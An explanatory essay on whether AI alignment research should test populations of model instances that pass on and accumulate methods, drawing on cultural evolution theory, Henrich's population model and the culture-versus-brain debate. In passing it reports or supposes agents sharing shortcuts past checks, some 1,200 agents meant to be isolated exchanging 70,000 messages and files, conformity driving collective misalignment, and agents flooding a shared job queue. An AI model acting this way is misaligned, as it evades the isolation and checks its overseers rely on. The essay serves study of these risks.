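# Should AI alignment study populations that accumulate culture rather than single models?

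## The question and the argument behind it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. It usually studies a single model, meaning one trained neural network whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay fixed once training ends. Some researchers argue that this focus is too narrow. They think dangerous abilities and shifts in values are more likely to arise among many running copies that share, keep and improve methods, much as human abilities grew through culture.

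In a typical safety test, an evaluator starts a fresh copy of a model, asks it to write malware, records whether it refuses or succeeds, and shuts it down. The copy has no memory of earlier tests and leaves nothing for the next one. If a thousand copies of the same model instead work on related jobs for a week, with a shared folder that all of them can read and write, they can learn from each other. A copy that starts on Friday reads what the others have noted since Monday, including which commands fail, which shortcut gets past a slow check, and perhaps that nobody minds the shortcut. It has the same weights as the copy that passed the test, but it may behave quite differently.

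Each running copy is an instance, with its own context (the text it has in front of it) and its own history. An agent is an instance that has tools and a task and acts over many steps. A population is a set of instances, of one model or several, that can affect one another directly or through what they leave behind. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding (the software that prompts them and connects them to tools) and their underlying model. In the folder example, the model and the scaffolding never change, so any difference between Monday's copy and Friday's comes from the context.

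Developers test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, with red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model to find its weaknesses, and with safety evaluations for particular dangers. These "almost always" describe one agent responding on its own, as Quadir wrote in August 2026 for City St George's, University of London, and the few tests of groups keep to one fixed size. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at that university, compares two sets of questions in *AI: the swarm is here* (2026). Evaluators ask whether a model can write malware, deceive an evaluator, plan over a long horizon or persuade a person. For a collective, they would ask whether agents can preserve discoveries from run to run, divide up work without a central planner, move to a new channel, or get around a constraint that stops each of them alone. Most of the dispute is about how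 far answers to the first set predict answers to the second.

### What counts as culture

Researchers who study cultural evolution use "culture" more broadly than most people do. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define it as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others by social transmission. They count learning from something another individual produced as social learning, so a model instance learns socially when it reads a file written by another instance, even one that stopped running days ago. Culture in this sense includes recipes, bug fixes and superstitions, but excludes anything an individual works out alone or has from birth. It is cumulative when successive learners improve it until it exceeds what one individual could develop alone.

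Brinkmann and colleagues treat culture as an evolving system with three properties. Variation means that different versions of a practice exist. Transmission means that these versions pass from one individual to another. Selection means that some versions spread and others fade because individuals adopt them at different rates. The paper's example is Europe between 1300 and 1600, where Chinese gunpowder added variation, the printing press changed transmission, and a revived taste for classical ideas changed selection. In the shared folder, three scripts for the same job would be variation, a later instance copying one of them would be transmission, and the gradual disappearance of the two that keep crashing would be selection.

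In the paper, "machine culture" means culture that machines mediate or generate. Its clearest example is Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its surprising moves included one that it estimated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but it rose suddenly after the match, partly because players copied the program's moves and partly because they began to find new ones of their own. Most of the paper's cases, like this one, involve learning between machines and people. The newer argument applies the same framework to populations in which teacher and learner are both model instances.

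The argument depends on culture accumulating, and only what a population retains can accumulate, so much of what agents do together does not count as culture here. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a DeepMind experiment in which mathematics agents had private direct messages, a public bulletin board, and a library that received the source file of every successful submission. A direct message saying "I am working on this lemma" influences one recipient once. Agents that start later can learn from a proof in the library, alter it, and submit a better one. Read literally, the definition of culture also covers the message, since it is information from another agent that affects behaviour, but the message is not retained for later agents to use.

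Division of labour under a manager differs in another way, because workers can finish a large job without learning anything from each other when the manager holds the plan. When Anthropic had swarms of agents build a computer game, one version of the prompt made a single agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it, while the baseline version told agents to form teams themselves. Anthropic observes that current agents cooperate well when they can treat another agent as a tool with a defined input and output, but struggle when they must treat it as a long-lived peer. Peers who keep a shared notebook might pass on skills to each other, which an agent used as a tool need not do.

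Agents may behave alike because they share training rather than culture, and confusing the two is the easiest mistake to make. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a new branch of the code. Agents in several runs of a fiction workshop titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though they had no guidance on subject. Anthropic's explanation is that instances of one model vary little, so they make the same choice in the same situation. Running the copies in isolation can in principle check this, since a habit that appears there comes from training.

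Models already absorb human culture in training. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* places them in a line with writing, print and film, as ways for people to draw on what others have learned. All copies of a model start with this same culture, so the culture at issue here is what they add afterwards and pass on. Their sameness also affects whether that culture can evolve, because selection has little to work on when copies all choose alike. Most of the variety within a one-model population has to come from differences in context.

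### How instances pass things on

AI instances have three channels for this. The quickest is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. In a 2025 experiment that Quadir reported, researchers paired agents at random and rewarded them when both picked the same name from a pool. Each agent could see only a limited record of its own recent encounters, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. Populations of 24 to 200 agents still settled on shared names. Only the context carried the convention, so clearing those records would have erased it.

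Shared memory, such as files, message boards or databases in which instances leave information for one another, lasts longer. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents in AI Village, a standing experiment with language-model agents, leave lessons learned, handoff notes, personal essays and poems for later versions of themselves. It adds that in a separate simulated world, written artefacts mattered only when other agents reused them. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied groups of three agents that had little more than this channel. The agents kept no context from one turn to the next, so anything that lasted had to be stored outside them. They could send messages and edit a shared text store that steadily decayed. They cooperated, worked out ways to manage the store and produced elaborate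 texts that changed over time.

The slowest channel is training on one another's output. Text that instances write ends up in the training data for a later model, so a habit that one generation learned socially becomes part of the next generation's weights. Brinkmann and colleagues thought future systems would inevitably train on a mixture of human and machine text. They warned of "model collapse", in which repeated training on machine-made data narrows a model's outputs to very few traits. A restart clears a bad habit held in context, and wiping a folder removes one stored there, but a habit in the weights comes back with every new instance until somebody retrains the model.

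### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for studying populations runs as follows.

1. Groups that share and keep methods gain abilities that no member could develop alone.
2. What members pass on changes in the passing.
3. AI instances already do both.
4. Tests of one instance do not reveal the result.

The first two premises come from research on people, and they suggest different dangers. If shared methods accumulate, a population may become able to do things that its makers never measured. If copying alters what it copies, the norms that a population acts on may also change. This would be value drift, a change in goals or norms over time that nobody chose. Collective misalignment is harmful behaviour by a group whose members do not show it when tested individually.

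Much of human history supports Premise 1, but it is less clear whether the premise applies to machines. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, started without any human games. Brinkmann and colleagues report that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered the strategies people had developed over centuries, and surpassed them. People rely on culture partly because no one lives long enough to gather that much experience, so a learner without that limit may need others less. However, Go has a clear winner and can be simulated perfectly with little compute, which isn't true of most work. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the premise holds for the tasks that worry safety researchers.

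Premise 2 plausibly holds for machines, even though computers can copy files without error, because instances seldom pass on exact copies of what they know. They summarise, select and reword, and each reader interprets the result in light of its own task. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that human social learning is imperfect and often loses information, and that repeated transmission tends to strengthen the effect of biases. They also expect machines to preserve some knowledge more faithfully than people do. Researchers would need to measure how much changes, and in which direction.

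Direct evidence supports premise 3, but its strength varies. *GlossoGen* (2026), a study of languages that arise among interacting agents, found that only fairly strong models could develop a language, but that new agents and even weaker models could then learn it. It concludes that present models have the "requisite ingredients" for cumulative cultural evolution, which is a claim only about capacity. Stronger evidence comes from outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate shared over 70,000 messages and files and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) interprets the reports of that episode as clear evidence of cultural transmission, because information and goals passed from one evaluation exercise to another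 through old texts. However, the transmission lasted only a few days, and human technology took many rounds of improvement to build.

The argument depends most on premise 4. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) supports it by reporting that conformity pushed populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. The paper concludes that aligning individuals does not guarantee collective safety. Another 2026 study, which Quadir describes, uses "misalignment" in a weaker sense, to mean a mismatch between the words that agents preferred individually and the word their group settled on in a matching game. The researchers distinguish this from a departure from human values.

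If copies of a model nearly always act alike in similar situations, then testing one copy is informative about all of them, which supports the single-model method. But behaviour that would be a minor nuisance from one agent can become a much larger problem when many agents do the same thing. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system of limited capacity, with no other means to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that requested a slot thirty times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

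No agent in that experiment needed to learn anything from another, so the jam was a population effect without culture. A researcher could justify testing groups from crowding alone. Premises 1 to 3 add culture, which makes a population's behavior depend on its history. If methods and norms build up, an afternoon's test of a whole population may not show what the same population does after a month with its notes.

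### Who has urged the shift

Researchers worried about groups of limited AI systems before they became interested in the culture such groups might accumulate. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities would more likely come from coordinating modular, task-bound services than from one monolithic agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) builds on this and suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of more limited agents with complementary skills. Both arguments are mainly about specialisation and would hold even if the agents never taught each other anything.

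Baronchelli's group came to the question by studying conventions. Its name-matching populations developed biases that the researchers could not trace to any individual agent. In May 2025 Baronchelli called this "a blind spot in most current AI safety work", as Quadir reported. In April 2026 *Agentic Microphysics* proposed a programme for growing collective failures in simulation from explicit rules of interaction. The forum post *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* makes the cultural claim most starkly. It begins with the large crosses on Alpine summits, which neither human biology nor economics explains well, and goes on to call cultural evolution that runs on AI an existential risk.

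After the OpenAI episode of July 2026, the discussion spread well beyond specialists. In September, TIME published *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous* (Pillay, 2026). In October, Morris (2026) proposed in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that rogue agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms. The same month, *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presented a self-described toy mathematical model in which collaboration creates a critical population size. Above that size, a population can take off even though no member has become more capable, so tests of small populations may miss the danger.

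The argument also has doubters. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), by the network scientist Petter Holme, responds to an essay in *Science* in which James Evans and colleagues reasoned from humanity's collective intelligence to that of AI agents. Holme admires Evans's research but complains that leading scientific outlets like to push the AI industry's narrative, and he gives collective superintelligence as an example.

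### Replace, add, or spend more

People who accept the four premises can still draw different conclusions. One is that alignment research should study populations instead of single models, but hardly anyone cited above defends it. *Agentic Microphysics* comes close when it describes the object of analysis as shifting from the isolated model to populations, but it then calls for designing interaction protocols alongside aligning individual models. Justifying a full replacement would require a very strong version of premise 4, in which tests of one instance reveal almost nothing about a group, and the identical branch names alone make that hard to believe.

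A more modest conclusion is that researchers should test populations as well as single models. Baronchelli takes this position, holding that questions about single models remain essential but are no longer sufficient. This conclusion requires only that some serious failures appear in groups but not in tests of individual models, and a handful of well-documented cases would establish that.

The remaining conclusion in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) is that the conditions under which agents interact deserve investment as serious as that given to aligning the agents themselves. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject this conclusion, arguing that most group failures begin with a flaw in the model and that fixing the flaw once fixes it in every copy. Examples of collective misalignment cannot answer that objection. Answering it requires estimating how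 many group failures start from a defect that a test of one instance would have caught, and how much effort it would take to find the others.

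## How a population comes to know more than any of its members

The claim that groups gain abilities no member could develop alone depends on a process anthropologists call the ratchet. Somebody makes a crude version of a tool and others copy it, perhaps unchanged for generations. Then somebody improves it, and people copy the improved version instead. Like a mechanical ratchet, which turns in only one direction, faithful copying keeps the group from sliding back to the old version until someone improves the tool again.

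Plenty of culture changes without getting better. First names go in and out of fashion, for instance, and nobody thinks the new ones work better. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the many definitions in use and reduced them to four core criteria:

1. A behaviour, or something it produces, changes.
2. Other individuals acquire the change by social learning.
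3. The change improves performance on some measure.
4. These steps repeat, so that performance keeps improving.

First names fail the third criterion. A group that solves a problem together and then disbands without teaching anyone fails the second. Meerkat pups can learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs provided by experimenters, but this habit fails the fourth because no meerkat refines it.

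Homing pigeons meet all four criteria. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, one bird learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer, and repeated this over five "generations". By the end, these chains of birds flew shorter routes than lone birds or unchanging pairs that kept making the same journey. But a route home can't be shorter than a straight line, which limits how much the pigeons can improve.

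Human culture seems more open-ended, and Mesoudi and Thornton list five extended criteria to capture the difference. Skills can depend on earlier skills, as calculus depends on arithmetic. One line of tools can branch into several, such as the bow and the spear-thrower. People can recombine ideas from different lines. They can also put an old device to a new use, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on iron hinges designed for cathedral doors. Finally, an invention can create new goals, as the car created a reason to improve rubber tyres. Mesoudi and Thornton found no evidence of these five in any other species, and they suspect that the extended criteria, rather than the core ones, explain human dominance. Derex's *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* similarly distinguishes refining the use of natural phenomena a group already exploits from learning to exploit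 new ones.

None of the nine criteria requires the result to exceed what one individual could develop alone, although most people, and the definition used here, distinguish cumulative culture that way. Mesoudi and Thornton treat exceeding the individual as an outcome of the process. They also doubt that anyone can test for it properly in people, who arrive at the laboratory with a lifetime of culture and stay for a few hours. The comparison is easier with AI instances, because researchers can run one alone for as long as they like and compare it with a group of its copies, which start with the same culture.

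### Henrich's model

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives the most influential account of how large a group must be to keep accumulating improvements in its culture. In its model, N people each have some level of skill, z, at a craft such as making nets. In every generation, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than their teacher, but a few find something better by luck. Average skill may rise or fall, depending on how large the losses are and how good the teacher was.

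Henrich starts from the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in any average into two parts: the effect of whom people copy, and the effect of errors in copying. When everybody copies the same best person, it becomes a simple sum:

change in average skill = (best skill − average skill) + average copying error

Henrich models copying error by assuming that each learner's skill comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. The curve peaks α below the teacher's level, so α is the typical loss, and β measures how widely learners differ. The few lucky learners raise the average to 0.577β above the peak (0.577 is Euler's constant, rounded), so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the teacher.

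The best person's expected lead over the average grows with the size of the group. Today's skills came from imperfect copying in the previous generation, so they have the same spread, β. Among N people with skills distributed this way, the best is expected to exceed the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The lead is zero in a group of one and about 6.9β in a group of 1,000.

Putting the two parts together gives

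Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where Δz̄ is the change in average skill per generation. Setting it to zero and solving for N gives the critical population, above which skill accumulates and below which it decays:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose α is 5 and β is 1. In a group of 1,000, the best person is 6.9 above the average and the average learner ends up 4.4 below the best person, so average skill rises by about 2.5 in a generation. In a group of 30, the best person is 3.4 above the average. The average learner still ends up 4.4 below the best person, so average skill falls by about 1. The break-even point is 83 people.

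| Typical loss (α) | Variation (β) | Share of learners who surpass the teacher | Critical population (N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 149 | about 83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 in 22,000 | about 12,400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 8 | about 4 |

The third column shows why the thresholds differ so much. When one learner in 149 surpasses the teacher, a group of 30 has less than a one-in-five chance of producing such a learner in a given generation. Halving β makes these learners so rare that the group must be about 150 times larger. Variation therefore helps, even when most of it is mistakes, because a few of the learners' varied misunderstandings will be improvements. If all the learners misunderstand a lesson in the same way, the next generation has nothing better to choose.

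Extra people, however, help less and less. Each doubling of the group adds 0.69β to the change in skill, whether the group grows from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. This is partly because the model is simple and follows one skill along one scale. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that it therefore meets all the core criteria but none of the extended ones. When later modellers made skills depend on earlier skills, learning became harder as knowledge grew, which could slow accumulation. When they let people combine ideas, the number of cultural traits often grew exponentially. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* modelled several populations that innovate separately and exchange migrants, and found that small changes in population size had disproportionately large effects on how much culture the populations held. Having ten times as many learners may therefore bring a modest or a very large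 benefit, depending on how well their discoveries combine.

### What the numbers suggest for AI

AI instances probably differ from Henrich's net-makers in both α and β. They can copy a file exactly, which suggests a small α. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, as the Anthropic agents did with their branch names, and this suggests a small β. A small α lowers the critical population, but a small β raises it.

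The threshold depends only on the ratio of α to β. If both are 0.1, the critical population is below two. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.01, it is about 12,400 again, even though the typical loss is fifty times smaller than in the first row of the table. So a population of agents may accumulate nothing even if its members copy almost perfectly. Making both α and β ten times smaller leaves the threshold unchanged but also makes the progress in each round ten times smaller. Agents might make up for that with more rounds, since a new instance can read a folder in minutes, while an apprentice needs years.

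If copying is exact, α and β are both zero and average skill never changes. A script that every instance runs and no instance edits will be as good in a month as it is today. Improving the script requires someone to rewrite it, which reintroduces errors.

The formula also allows for cases in which population size hardly matters. If a learner can test each change and undo any that make things worse, the typical result is no worse than its source. Then α is zero or negative and N* falls below one, so a single line of successors keeps improving without a larger population to choose from. Henrich accepted that this could happen with simple skills but thought it rare in human crafts, because within a few generations people find the improvements that ordinary trial and deduction can reveal, and only the obscure ones remain. Software with automatic tests looks closer to the simple case, at least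 until agents have made the easy fixes. Choosing between research plans looks more like net-making, since a bad choice may take months to show.

Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate α and β for particular tools by experiment. A similar experiment on a model would cost little. Researchers could give the same notes to several hundred instances, score what each produces, and compare the scores with that of the instance that wrote the notes. They could then repeat the test with different models, tools or instructions to see how much β rises. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes copying fidelity, connectedness and diversity as three ways to increase innovation, each of which can also do harm, and judges that diversity has the most potential but is the hardest to manage. Developers who run thousands of copies of one model have so far relied mainly on copying fidelity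 and connectedness.

### Experiments with groups of people

Caldwell and Millen produced a ratchet in the laboratory in 2008. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes how they formed miniature societies of four people who built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. They repeatedly replaced members with newcomers, so knowledge had to pass to people who had not been there at the start. The towers still grew taller over the generations. Mesoudi and Thornton report that designs became more alike within a chain than between chains, as expected if people were copying. The chains also became more alike over time, probably because some designs are better wherever they arise. The experiment meets the core criteria, but taller towers alone do not show that a group did better than one person could with as much practice.

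Derex and colleagues varied group size in a 2013 experiment. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they recruited 366 male students and put them in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students played a computer game for 15 rounds, earning points by making either an arrowhead or a fishing net, both of which were demonstrated at the start. The net earned more points but was harder to make. After each round, students could see how the other members of their group had scored and watch one member's procedure step by step. Derex's team reported that larger groups did better.

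Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups did worse. The result of such a comparison depends on how one scores a group. Sixteen people make eight times as many attempts as two, so their best product will usually be better even if nobody learns from anybody. A fair test of social learning has to remove that advantage. Similarly, AI developers often run a model many times on one problem and keep the best answer. A population of agents should have to beat that method with the same amount of computing.

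Muthukrishna and colleagues came closer to measuring Henrich's N in 2014. In some of their chains, each generation consisted of one newcomer who learned from one predecessor. In others, five newcomers could each learn from five predecessors. The tasks, image editing and tying complicated knots, were harder than building with spaghetti, and the chains with five teachers did markedly better. Henrich's formula predicts this result. With one teacher, ln N is zero, so skill declines whenever the typical loss exceeds 0.577β. Having five teachers to choose from adds 1.6β in every generation.

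But more teachers do not always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues had people fold paper planes and measured how far they flew. The planes improved over the generations when each person had one teacher to copy, but not when there were two or four. Having several teachers may have overloaded people's memory. Henrich's learners identify the best teacher without effort, whereas real ones must watch, compare and remember. An instance that has to find the one good method on a crowded message board may face a similar problem.

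In a 2016 experiment, Derex and Boyd compared groups in which everyone could learn from everyone with groups whose members were only partly connected. Participants could develop a product along separate paths that led to different best designs, and they could combine results from different paths into new products. The partly connected groups accumulated more, probably because fully connected people converge on the first path that looks promising and then have nothing different to combine. But separation also slows the spread of good designs, which may die out before others adopt them.

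Henrich's formula cannot produce that result, because splitting up a population only lowers N. Recombination can produce it, which is why the extended criteria matter in practice. Agents that all read a single folder are a fully connected population. If Derex and Boyd's finding carries over, several teams with their own folders and occasional exchanges could become more capable than one large pool, and a safety test of the large pool would underestimate what the teams can do.

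### Tasmania and the dispute over population size

Henrich designed his model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. At a site called Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 around 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 around 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, though stone tools had become finer over the same period.

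Henrich argues that isolation caused the decline by shrinking the pool of learners. He estimates that a population of 4,000 would have had about 800 people learning a given craft, after excluding children, the old and whichever sex did not practise it. That was too few to sustain skills that were hard to copy, but enough for easy ones. His formula implies, for example, that a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 turns progress into decline only for skills whose ratio of α to β is between about 7.5 and 8.9, so some crafts could improve while others decayed. He rejects the idea that a cold coast made complex tools unnecessary, since people in Tierra del Fuego, which is further south, made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process with seven tools. They also kept in contact with the mainland.

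Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reply that archaeologists know of only one artefact that the Tasmanians stopped making, the bone point. It was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians continued to weave baskets and build waterproof shelters, which look harder. Vaesen and colleagues also count seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult products that survived, but Henrich describes the boats as crude rafts that women pulled along as they swam.

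Henrich wrote that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" the other items on his list. A tool that never existed on the island is not evidence of decline there, so the case for decline depends mostly on the bone points. His best defence is that people may have used some bone tools to make fitted winter clothing, in which case the Tasmanians also lost a harder skill. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little depended on one example, and they left Tasmania for a separate paper. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves the model without clear support from the case it was meant to explain.

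Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations for *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen had found that the link between population size and skill disappears if learners copy whatever is most common, and holds only for some population sizes if they copy at random. The link also disappears if learners copy only their parents.

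On parents, Henrich and colleagues have a good answer. The 2004 paper already included a version in which learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole expression by p:

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Change slows, but the critical population stays the same as long as p is above zero. Henrich and colleagues also cite evidence that infants, children and adults all look for signs of skill when choosing whom to copy, and that Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. They argue that a model of pure conformity is unrealistic because people combine conformity with attention to success. That may be true of people, but a population of agents that only adopts the most common method in a shared folder would gain little from being large.

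Vaesen and colleagues also object to Henrich's claim that people switch to something easier to copy after their population shrinks. They imagine a village whose nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100 after an epidemic. The village might practise more, trade, or accept the smaller catch, since it has fewer people to feed. They also question whether "complex" should mean "hard to copy". Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) had examined several definitions in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*. Under one, based on how a tool's parts depend on each other, population size matters only in some conditions.

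The argument predates these exchanges. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) answered the anthropologist Dwight Read, who replied in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that data from hunter-gatherers contradict the theory. In *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, Read and Andersson (2020) argued that the model works only with implausibly high levels of skill. They prefer to explain complex tools by risk, meaning the danger that a food source will fail.

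Field data are similarly divided. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two supported population size as an explanation. One covered 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania, and the other covered 45 food-producing societies. The other six studies did not support it, and in four of those only risk predicted how complex the tools were. Specialisation, which larger societies make possible, could also explain the two positive results. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice, so a society's tools can become more complex even while fewer people learn each craft.

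The effect of population size seems to depend on the type of society. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Mark Collard also co-wrote the 2016 critique, so one of the critics has published evidence for the effect. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that in several surveys of hunter-gatherers, risk predicted complexity better than population density did. These results count against population size as a general driver of complexity. They are still consistent with the ratchet, which requires people to learn from one another but has no universal minimum population.

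Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies counted the wrong people, because their theory concerns the effective population, meaning everyone who shares information. A census of one foraging band misses the neighbours from whom its members learn. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody can directly count the effective population of a prehistoric society. For AI agents, the corresponding number is the number of others whose work a newcomer reads and can compare. Ten agents that study a library left by thousands of earlier instances have a much larger effective population than a thousand agents that never open one another's files, each of which has an effective population of one. Developers can log which agent read which file, so a safety researcher could report this number instead of a headcount.

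## Whether culture or individual intelligence made humans powerful

The case for studying populations relies on human history, but scholars disagree about what made humans powerful. If it was know-how passed down between generations, AI instances that keep and share methods might gain power in the same way. If it was the individual human brain, safety researchers have a good reason to keep studying single models.

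### The case for culture

Joseph Henrich, whose model ties skill to population size, attributes human power to inherited know-how. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the mathematics of cultural evolution in the 1980s, agree. They argue that a person alone is a poor problem-solver, and that people can live in deserts and on sea ice because each generation inherits techniques that nobody could invent in one lifetime.

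Henrich's best-known evidence is the fate of European explorers who ran out of supplies. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in central Australia, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They ate nardoo, a fern, without knowing all the steps the local Yandruwandha used to make it safe. Camels that escaped from such an expedition did well, as Henrich points out in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (Patel, 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A camel can smell water a mile away and detoxify plants in its own gut, while people depend on learned recipes for much of this.

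People can use cultural recipes successfully without understanding why they work. Bitter cassava contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste, so a sensible person might stop there and be poisoned over the years. South American peoples developed a much longer process that removes the danger. Henrich thinks families that processed cassava more thoroughly were healthier and had more children, and that others copied them. When cassava reached Africa without the full process, people ate it badly processed and developed goitre. Boyd and two colleagues asked Hadza foragers in Tanzania about their bows. The Hadza understood some of the mechanics, but not the importance of how the wood compresses, and they had never tried other materials.

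Henrich also doubts that brainpower explains why one human population spread across Eurasia about 70,000 years ago. Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and he says human brains have shrunk over the past 10,000 years. But he puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at only 0.24, so size accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. If size predicts ability this poorly, the Neanderthals' larger brains are weak evidence either way.

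### Why the brain still matters

In a later interview with Patel, the writer Scott Alexander called the explorer comparison unfair because Aboriginal Australians had a 50,000-year head start. He argued that a team of ethnobotanists with modern methods would need far less time to work out which plants are safe, and that a superintelligence might be faster still because it could learn more from each example and divide the work among its copies. Alexander was defending intelligence, but copies that divide up a search and pool their findings are also a population.

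The explorers and the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain, so comparing them shows how much inherited knowledge matters to humans, but not how much the brain itself matters. To measure the brain's effect, someone would have to give human culture to an animal with a different kind of brain. People have tried this with chimpanzees, and those raised in human homes never learned to say more than a few words.

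Henrich accepts that culture needed a particular kind of brain, and he proposes how it arose. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and tissue for learning from others is worth having only if others know something useful. In a species with little culture, an animal does better to solve problems alone. Henrich suggests that three things helped our ancestors past this obstacle two or three million years ago. The climate was changing too fast for genes to adapt in time, but slowly enough that parents' knowledge was still useful. Our ancestors had hands that could use tools. Predators also probably drove them into large groups, in which somebody was more likely to know something worth copying. From then on, culture favoured brains better at learning from others, and those brains could sustain more culture.

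The choice between culture and brains is partly a false one for human origins. There is strong evidence that most of what a person can do depends on culturally inherited know-how, but much weaker evidence that a better brain would add little.

### Many innovators or one mind

In a 2008 blog debate, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this disagreement to AI. Hanson argued that economic progress had come from many people making small improvements and sharing or selling them, so he expected AI to advance the same way, with no single project getting far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that one AI able to improve its own design could overtake everyone else, because fairly small changes to the brain had made humans enormously more powerful than chimpanzees. Thousands of AI instances with a shared memory don't fit either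 position neatly, because they are many innovators inside one project.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, took a position closer to Hanson's in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence always depends on a situation, including a body, an upbringing and tools. Children who grow up outside human culture do not acquire language. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have had little to learn and few problems to practise on, and people with very high IQs today do not gain proportionate power. Chollet concluded that our surroundings now limit us more than our brains do, and that it is civilisation as a whole that improves itself. He reasoned that since no person could build a superhuman AI alone, no single AI would build a better one alone.

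In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky argues that geniuses are a poor guide to the limits of intelligence, since all human brains share nearly the same design. If they were a good guide, the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket would prove that humans could not reach the Moon. In response to Chollet's point about children who grow up alone, he argues that evolution never had to build a brain that could manage without other people, but an engineer might. His favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which is a fair answer to the claim that a lone system can never overtake a human tradition, though Go is an unusually easy case.

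Chollet also claimed that brains were never an important bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but cannot run new physics or biology experiments. He suggests that other bottlenecks might limit the speedup in progress to 50-fold, which would still be an enormous change. He largely agrees with Chollet that science has not accelerated in recent decades, but he blames human bureaucracies and would not expect the same problem inside a single unified agent.

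Yudkowsky argues that human brains combine badly, citing a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum led by four chess masters. He attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of human speech. The result is poor evidence that culture is weak, because this was only one game and the crowd had no successive generations in which to improve its methods. Kasparov himself had learned from a long tradition of other people's games.

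In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky also questions Chollet's emphasis on individual agents. He says that if a system behaves coherently and pursues a goal, it matters little whether people think of it as one agent or a hundred. He may be right about the danger, but an evaluator who tests one of the hundred still has to work out what they could do together. Also, a population whose norms drift may not pursue any one goal coherently.

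### The sharp left turn

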